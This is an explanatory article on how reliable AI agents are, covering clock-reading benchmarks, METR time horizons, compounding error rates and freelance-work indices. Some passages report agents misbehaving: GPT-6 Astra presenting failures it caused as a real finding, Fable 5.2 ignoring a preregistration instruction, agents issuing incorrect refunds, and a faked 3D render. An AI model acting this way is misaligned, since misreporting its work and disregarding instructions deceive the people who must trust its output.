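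The models' mistakes were also much larger. When people misread a clock, they were typically three minutes out, while the models were typically out by one to three hours. Arithmetic was not the problem, since models that read a clock correctly could nearly always add hours to the time or convert it to another time zone, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported in 2025.

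One cause is that models take shortcuts, such as answering with the time usually shown in watch advertisements, ten past ten. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, answered "10:10" for 73 per cent of real clock photographs, though hardly any of the clocks showed that time. GPT-5 did so for more than 20 per cent. Image generators also draw ten past ten when asked for another time, as *It's Always 10:10* (2026) documents.

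Newer models have closed much of the gap with people in reading clocks. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best score on ClockBench was 13.3 per cent in September 2025 and that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 66.7 per cent a year later, compared with 90.7 per cent for people. The remaining gap may be mostly due to training data. In *Time Wizard*, Tirmazi (2026) trained a very small model on 2,796 photographs of clocks in 142 seconds. It read 59 per cent of 200 new photographs to within a minute, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 21.5 per cent. The comparison favours the small model, because the new photographs came from the same collection as its training examples.

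Fu and colleagues, whose work Stanford HAI summarises, drew the opposite conclusion. After they trained models on 5,000 computer-drawn clocks, the models improved on similar drawings but not on real photographs or distorted dials, so they suspected that models have trouble combining visual cues. But both results fit a simpler explanation, that a model learns to read the kinds of clock in its training data. In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the clocks in existing training data were mostly synthetic and uniform, and that training on varied real photographs improved reading.

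Besides clocks, models also struggle with everyday questions about pictures and videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone had stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1 per cent right, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 per cent. The models did worst on questions about what people were thinking or how they related to one another. Most errors came from missing or misjudging something visible in the scene, and only 5 per cent came from faulty logic.

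The gap on these questions shows why our sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what AI can do. A person who can solve olympiad problems can certainly read a clock, because people learn to read clocks long before they can solve such problems. A model's training need not follow that order, since developers can give it millions of written proofs and very few pictures labelled with the time. The gap doesn't measure vision in general, because the researchers threw out any question on which human reviewers disagreed.

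### Whether people are any better

People take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues point to similar findings in animal psychology and education. Some pupils, for example, learn which phrases earn marks. In Lohn's comparison, an unfamiliar accent caused about as much trouble for human transcribers as for the machine. Some tasks that people might be expected to do well are hard for both people and machines. In *FriendBench* (2026), which tests whether a viewer can tell friends from strangers, the best models were as accurate as a crowd of people, at about two in three. However, the models tended to answer "stranger", and adding video to the sound did not improve their results. Doctors also overlook signs of illness. When the new sepsis model detected a case, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the hospital.

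Human confidence isn't much of a safeguard either. The people who answered the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* marked the answers they were unsure of, but about three quarters of their mistakes were on answers they had felt sure about, according to figures from Guo and colleagues.

The pattern of AI's failures counts against it, though it would be unfair to reject a system just because it fails in new conditions. The size of an error matters, since misreading a clock by three minutes may make someone miss the start of a meeting, while misreading it by two hours can wreck a day's plans. Different models' errors are also correlated, even across companies. When at least five models failed one of Guo and colleagues' questions, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. A hospital that asks a second model to check the first may therefore get the same mistake twice. Employers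 know from long experience how tired or badly trained people go wrong, but a model can pass every hard test they set and then fail at something nobody thought to test.

### What broad training leaves outside

A stronger reply is that distribution shift matters less as training gets broader. If P includes X-rays from a thousand hospitals and invoices from every country, data from a new hospital or a German supplier is no longer outside it. Broad training brings P closer to almost any Q that a user is likely to encounter.

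Models are getting better even at things nobody singled out for them, so an argument that relies on last year's list of failures will be out of date. Scores on Guo and colleagues' questions rose from 30 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, although the questions were new and developers could hardly have prepared for them. Models may have improved at clocks, by contrast, only because ClockBench drew developers' attention to them. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, models look for mistakes in photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 per cent in November 2025 to 80 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*, although the test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

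Broad training has limits, though. It adds new shortcuts along with new examples. Models' tendency to answer "10:10" when reading clocks, for instance, probably comes from the huge number of online pictures of watches set to that time. Rare cases still contribute little to the average loss. More old data also doesn't help when the right answer has changed. A model trained only on text from before a tax rate changed will give the old rate unless someone supplies the new one.

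AI can even cause such changes. Wong and colleagues note that a sepsis alarm may change when doctors order antibiotics and blood cultures, the same events researchers use to decide who had sepsis. At their four sites the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same, perhaps because staff had worked with the old alarm for years. After a hospital installs its first alarm, its past records may become a worse guide to its patients.

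## How small error rates spoil long tasks

AI systems fail in familiar conditions too, though less often, and over a long job even rare failures add up. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to close its monthly accounts, which takes 100 steps such as opening an invoice, matching it to an order and entering a payment. The agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the accounts. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a clean run is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. For a success rate p per step and n steps, it is

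P = pⁿ

This assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance of a clean run rises to about 90 per cent. With an error rate e per step and a share r of errors repaired, the formula becomes

P = [1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

Repairing nine errors in ten lets the agent do jobs about ten times as long. The chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors still falls as jobs get longer, and at 1,000 steps it is back to 37 per cent.

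### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same multiplication applies when an agent repeats a whole task. If an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time, its chance of at least one success in five independent tries is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent, and its chance of five successes is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. Researchers call these pass@5 and pass^5. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test every attempt and keep one that works, but a company whose agent pays refunds to customers cares about pass^5 because every attempt takes effect.

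An AI agent's repeated tries at the same task tend to agree with each other more than independent tries would. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance across all the tasks of at least one success in five tries would be 66 per cent, and its chance of five successes would be 34 per cent. If every try had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, those figures would be 97 and 3 per cent. An agent with consistent results is easier to manage than one with the same average whose results vary randomly on every task, provided its owner can find out which tasks it always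 completes, which it always fails, and which give mixed results.

A benchmark score that counts only the tasks an agent gets right on all five tries doesn't determine how often it succeeds on a single try. If an agent scores 60 per cent on this measure, its average success rate on a single try could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if it never solves the other tasks, to about 90 per cent, if all the tasks are equally hard for it. In either case, it fails at least once on two tasks in five.

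### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count because there is no agreed definition of a step. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

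The horizon describes how hard a task is. An agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* put the best 50 per cent horizon at about 17 hours as of spring 2026, and the AI critic Gary Marcus put it at 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours, according to the author and investor Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR warned that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours, and it has since added longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports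 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no success rate and adds that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

These numbers are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that few long tasks have known human times. When METR (2026) introduced the set of tasks behind that estimate, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but hardly change how fast they grow. A tenfold increase in the horizon also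 isn't equally hard at every length. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

Marcus mainly objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent. METR agrees that it can't measure a 99 per cent horizon well, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Anyone who wants a figure for dependable work has to calculate it from a model.

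### A constant failure rate

The simplest such model comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Let S(t) be the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes. Ord supposes that a long task is a chain of shorter ones, that the agent has to get through all of them, and that only their total length matters. A task of length a + b is then a task of length a followed by one of length b, so

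S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

Only an exponential curve behaves this way, so S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per minute of human work. At the 50 per cent horizon h, S is one half. That makes λ equal to ln 2 / h, and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

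Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts:

| Success rate | Share of h | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.152 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

An agent that has a 50 per cent chance of completing two days' human work would be 99 per cent reliable only on jobs that take a person about a quarter of an hour.

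### Where the data depart from the model

Measured success rates fall more gradually with task length than they do in Ord's model. In the model, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be between a sixth and a quarter, and the spring 2026 figures of 4 hours at 80 per cent and 16 hours at 50 per cent also give a quarter. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than an exponential curve with the same 50 per cent horizon would predict.

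Figures from real work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents at the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long, so Ord's model predicts a completion rate of 0.46², or 21 per cent. OpenAI's estimate was 35 per cent. For March, the model predicts 5 per cent and OpenAI estimated 13 per cent.

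Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a 2026 passage in which he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The usual formula is S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where κ = 1 gives a constant rate and a smaller κ gives a falling one. Zhao cites Hamilton's estimate that κ is 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

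For a given h, a failure rate that falls during a task makes short tasks less reliable, because more of the failures come early. With h at 16 hours, the 99 per cent horizon is 14 minutes if the failure rate is constant (κ = 1), about 9 minutes if κ is 0.9, and 50 seconds if κ is 0.6. Nobody has enough data at 99 per cent to say which value of κ is closest, so a company should treat "1.5 per cent of the horizon" as a guess that could be many times too generous.

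Zhao argues that METR's curves don't establish that the failure rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose that an agent's half-life is ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. Its overall success rate drops by 22 per cent between one-hour and two-hour tasks, but by only 7 per cent between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks. The failure rate within each kind of task is constant, but the overall failure rate falls because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. OpenAI's tasks differ enough for it to matter, since agents succeeded on 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and on 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

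Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row at a task as to succeed once at a similar task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. In METR's data it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. But the inference assumes that runs of a task are independent, and Zhao grants that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

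The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. For ordinary internal work, Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure for vague requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones.

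### Twelve measures of reliability

A time horizon still compresses everything into pass or fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure how agents behave as well as how often they succeed. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who expect AI to take decades to spread. Their 12 measures fall into four groups:

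- Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether the runs cost about the same.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, or when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Tasks at 80 per cent confidence should succeed 80 per cent of the time (calibration), and successes should get higher confidence than failures (discrimination). A third score combines the two.
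- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations do.

The overall score averages the first three groups. Safety is kept separate because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a disaster the hundredth time would still have a good average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent tried each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where possible. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of every task, made its tools fail 20 per cent of the time, renamed fields in the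 data, and asked it afterwards how sure it was.

Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. All the models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed it on the next. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some still did worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so on open-ended tasks an agent's confidence is still a poor guide to which answers need checking. The most recent models broke far fewer rules.

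Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the researchers' definition of consistency. An agent that succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, but three successes score 0.04. A model that improves from no successes to three therefore loses almost all of its consistency score, although any customer would prefer the improved version. This objection doesn't apply to the results on rewording or discrimination.

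Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Earlier checks had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The agents looked much better calibrated on these tasks, because the full set had penalised some of them for being confident in correct answers. The study used only two benchmarks, which are a small sample of what agents do, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations.

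Gupta (2025) had found a similar sensitivity to wording in *ReliabilityBench*, an earlier and much smaller experiment in which agents attempted 20 office tasks, such as booking a meeting or finding the cheapest flight. Agents using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 96.9 per cent of runs with the original instructions and 88.1 per cent after Gupta had paraphrased them and added distractions and corrections. When Gupta made tools time out or return incomplete data, success fell by 7.5 per cent for a simple agent and by 10 per cent for one that reflected on its failures. These figures are only indicative, because the experiment used old models and two runs per task.

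### How much error-checking helps

People make many mistakes in a long project and still finish it because they notice and correct them. The obvious objection to the multiplication argument is that agents can do this too. METR's staff saw signs of this in 2025 when they read transcripts of failed runs. Newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an older one had repeated the action that failed.

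The growth of the horizon also supports the objection. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, which in Ord's model is a failure rate of 1.2 per cent per minute of human work. A horizon of 16 hours corresponds to 0.07 per cent. Only mistakes that ruin the task count towards this rate, so it falls when agents repair more of their mistakes as well as when they make fewer. Anyone who multiplies raw error rates and concludes that agents can never do long tasks is therefore wrong. But the measured horizons already reflect these repairs, so a company can't count them again to improve the 99 per cent figure.

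Gupta measured how often agents recover from faults. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 (81 per cent) and the reflective one from 35 of 52 (67 per cent). For 100 steps with a 1 per cent error rate, these recovery rates raise the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error from 37 per cent to about 83 and 72 per cent respectively. Agents in real use would probably do worse, because many of Gupta's faults came with an error message, while an agent that misreads 1.250,00 as 1.25 gets none.

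To catch a silent error, the agent has to notice its own mistake, and the results on GAIA suggest that it often can't. A second model may not help much if it tends to make the same mistakes. Errors also do more damage in some tasks than in others. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, found that success declined most steeply on a cipher task, in which one wrong early edit invalidates every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards.

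People may be better than AI systems at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people correct their earlier mistakes more often, but pointed out that mixing strong and weak performers would produce the same slower decline in success.

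Checking works best when something outside the agent does it, such as software tests or a program that verifies proofs. Suppose a perfect check at the end of the 100-step job sends the agent back to the start whenever it finds an error. The agent will take about 273 steps on average to get a clean result. If the check runs after every ten steps, the agent repeats only the last ten, and the average falls to about 111. Both figures assume that the agent can undo what it did, which may not be true of a wrong refund, since the money has already left the account. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

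## How much paid computer work AI agents can complete

METR gives agents complete instructions and a clear test of success, but paying clients often provide neither. Someone who orders an animated advertisement wants it to look professional, and no program can reliably check that. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore collected projects that professionals had already finished, most of them for the freelance market, and had people compare AI agents' attempts with the professionals' work. The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

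### How the Remote Labor Index works

The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

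An agent gets the brief and the files and has to submit finished work. Three judges decide whether the work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's version, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed checklists, but a design could look amateurish even if it satisfied every item.

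In the first round, the judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. But nearly every attempt failed, and two judges who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex. The judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, which is long enough to notice a missing file but perhaps not a subtle mistake in a building plan.

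The index leaves out much computer work, including anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out search-engine optimisation, because the results take time to appear, and back-end programming, because judges can't easily assess it in a web browser. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers the scores, since programming is one of the things agents do best.

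### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The highest automation rate has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July 2026 results, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest score.

| Round | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 |
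| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | not in the announcement |

Many articles give Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent, the first published figure. Judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects by then, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the score would have been 14.6 per cent if the other 22 had all failed.

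The rise up to July came partly from better working conditions. In the first round, agents had the $30 cap that Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes. They worked in either a command line or a simulated desktop, with tools for generating images, speech and video. By July, each model had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Fable 5 had a higher cap because its text cost more per unit. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same programs and kind of critic and did much worse, so the conditions can't explain most of Fable 5's lead.

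Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe the budget or tools behind Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent, which the model scored below its highest effort setting. The methods are in a separate document. The announcement also gives scores for other recent models: 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, 20.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic tested its own models under similar conditions, the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is mostly due to the model itself.

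Luck can't explain the jump either. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on 41.3 per cent is about six percentage points either way. But luck could explain the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which is a single project.

These scores can't sensibly be converted into a time horizon. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the July results by how long each project had taken a professional, success didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at jobs a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game. Human working time predicts difficulty fairly well in programming, where METR does much of its testing, but hardly at all across this mixture of trades.

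### Failures that look like successes

Many of the early failures were obvious. In 2025 about 18 per cent of submissions had corrupt or empty files and 36 per cent were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client's brief called for eight minutes. The most common fault, in 46 per cent of submissions, was poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes. In other submissions, a house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did best at editing audio, generating logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

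By July the failures were harder to spot. One client wanted a floor plan, a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block. In another project, Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the claws holding the stone were crude and rounded. None of the three Fable 5 samples that the Center for AI Safety published would have passed as finished work.

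Such failures are a problem for anyone who wants AI to judge the work. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3 per cent of the work of four older models, about the same share as human judges had. Among newer models, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, about 2.9 and 2.3 times as many as human judges did.

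The automation rate rose two and a half times from the older models to Opus 4.8, but the AI judge's scores showed a nearly sixfold rise. The judge did put the models in almost the right order, so it can help to show which of two models is better. But to catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes. Agents are bad at operating that kind of software, which leads them both to fake pictures and to miss the fakes when they act as judges.

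### Epoch AI's own jobs

Freelance projects come from many clients with different standards, but employers can test AI on work they know well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed giving AI people's regular work tasks and repeating the test as models improve. Researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job and found that AI failed every task, although he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

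Epoch has since expanded the test to 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the planning of research projects. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch scored the results with a rubric listing what it would expect of an employee's work.

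In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items on average. Epoch would hand a task over to AI only if it met 100 per cent of them, and would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a person had submitted them. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 65 per cent of the work. The items the models missed may also be the hardest. For example, the models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

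One missing item can seriously damage an agent's work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, and it set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed it.

Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that AI has mastered means the average will rise more slowly than AI improves.

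*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two models and four others on 11 tasks at Epoch, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This is compatible with Fable 5.2 matching a professional on 99 freelance projects, because a model can do many pieces of work well without being dependable enough to take over a task. However, the sample is small and comes from one employer, and people who set the standard for their own replacements may be strict.

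### Agents' Last Exam

A third approach is to use only tasks with answers that a conventional program can check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes 122 such tasks from 55 branches of industry, including turning a company's annual report into structured data, laying out a circuit board and calculating legal fees from a billing register. A program compares each result with a hidden reference answer, so agents get no credit for appearance alone. This approach leaves out much professional work, such as designing a logo or giving advice, because it has no single right answer.

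In late November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the published table, fully completing 45.9 per cent of the tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 43.4 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 per cent. Gemini scored 77.4 per cent when partly finished work earned credit, so here too an agent can do most of what a grader looks for and still leave more than half the tasks unfinished.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure, at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. The leaderboard excluded the other nine because a fallback model had taken part in them.

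Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so no single percentage represents all paid computer work. In Snorkel AI's list of other professional benchmarks, the top scores are 46 per cent for legal work, 21 per cent for a general set of workplace tasks, and 16 per cent for building financial models in spreadsheets.

### When simple errors are rare

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Fable 5.2 before its public release to find what a model that makes few simple mistakes still gets wrong. He described the trials in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. Mollick thinks the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He also thinks its uneven capability has become harder to describe because the gaps are now in taste and judgement.

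In one trial, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the service's first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had produced it. He stopped before the launch because he worried that the model would take customers' money and give them something poor. The trial is good evidence that the model can plan a business, but it did not test whether the model can run one.

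Mollick also asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website with a piece on each of 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident explanations of poems that didn't draw on what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick complained. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions.

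The third trial was to write an original research paper. Fable 5.2 estimated that registrations of new companies rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick found the research design clever and the paper better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. The paper was 182 pages long because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism from its reviewing agents and never cut anything.

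The model also failed to follow an instruction, which is more serious than a fault of taste. Mollick had told it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods in advance so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had seen earlier results, which weakens the paper's evidence. Mollick adds that no human has fully checked the results, so there may be other faults of this kind.

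These are one expert's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and he had no professional's work to compare the model's with. They still fit Epoch's findings. In both cases the model did a large amount of competent work but misjudged its purpose, a mistake that readers will often take longer to notice than a corrupt file.

### Why a project isn't a job

For each project in the Remote Labor Index, someone has already worked out what the client needs and written it down. The researchers made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to finish the work. In most jobs, employees have to find out much of this themselves and are expected to raise problems that nobody asked about.

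Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the owner must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, which a good accountant would have warned her about in case the sale was delayed.

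Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #23* describes a job as including tasks such as winning a client's trust and making decisions for which some person must answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that even OpenAI's research agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A job is also a long series of projects, so mistakes accumulate even when the error rate is low. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out.

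### What a rising score means for business

A client who hires an agent doesn't know beforehand whether its work will be among the 41 per cent that passes, so someone has to check it. Suppose a freelancer charges F, an agent's attempt costs c, checking it costs k, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is

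c + k + (1 − p)F

This is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer only if c + k is less than pF. On the median $200 project, the client could spend up to $32 on the attempt and the check at Fable 5's success rate, and up to $83 at Fable 5.2's. Fable 5's spending cap alone was $150, although many attempts will have cost less. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every failure, and the fake bathroom is a reason to doubt that.

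Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings, autoflation, makes AI look better because it includes the cost of an agent's successful attempts but not the cost of failed attempts or checking. The automation rate can also make AI look better than it is, because it gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value.

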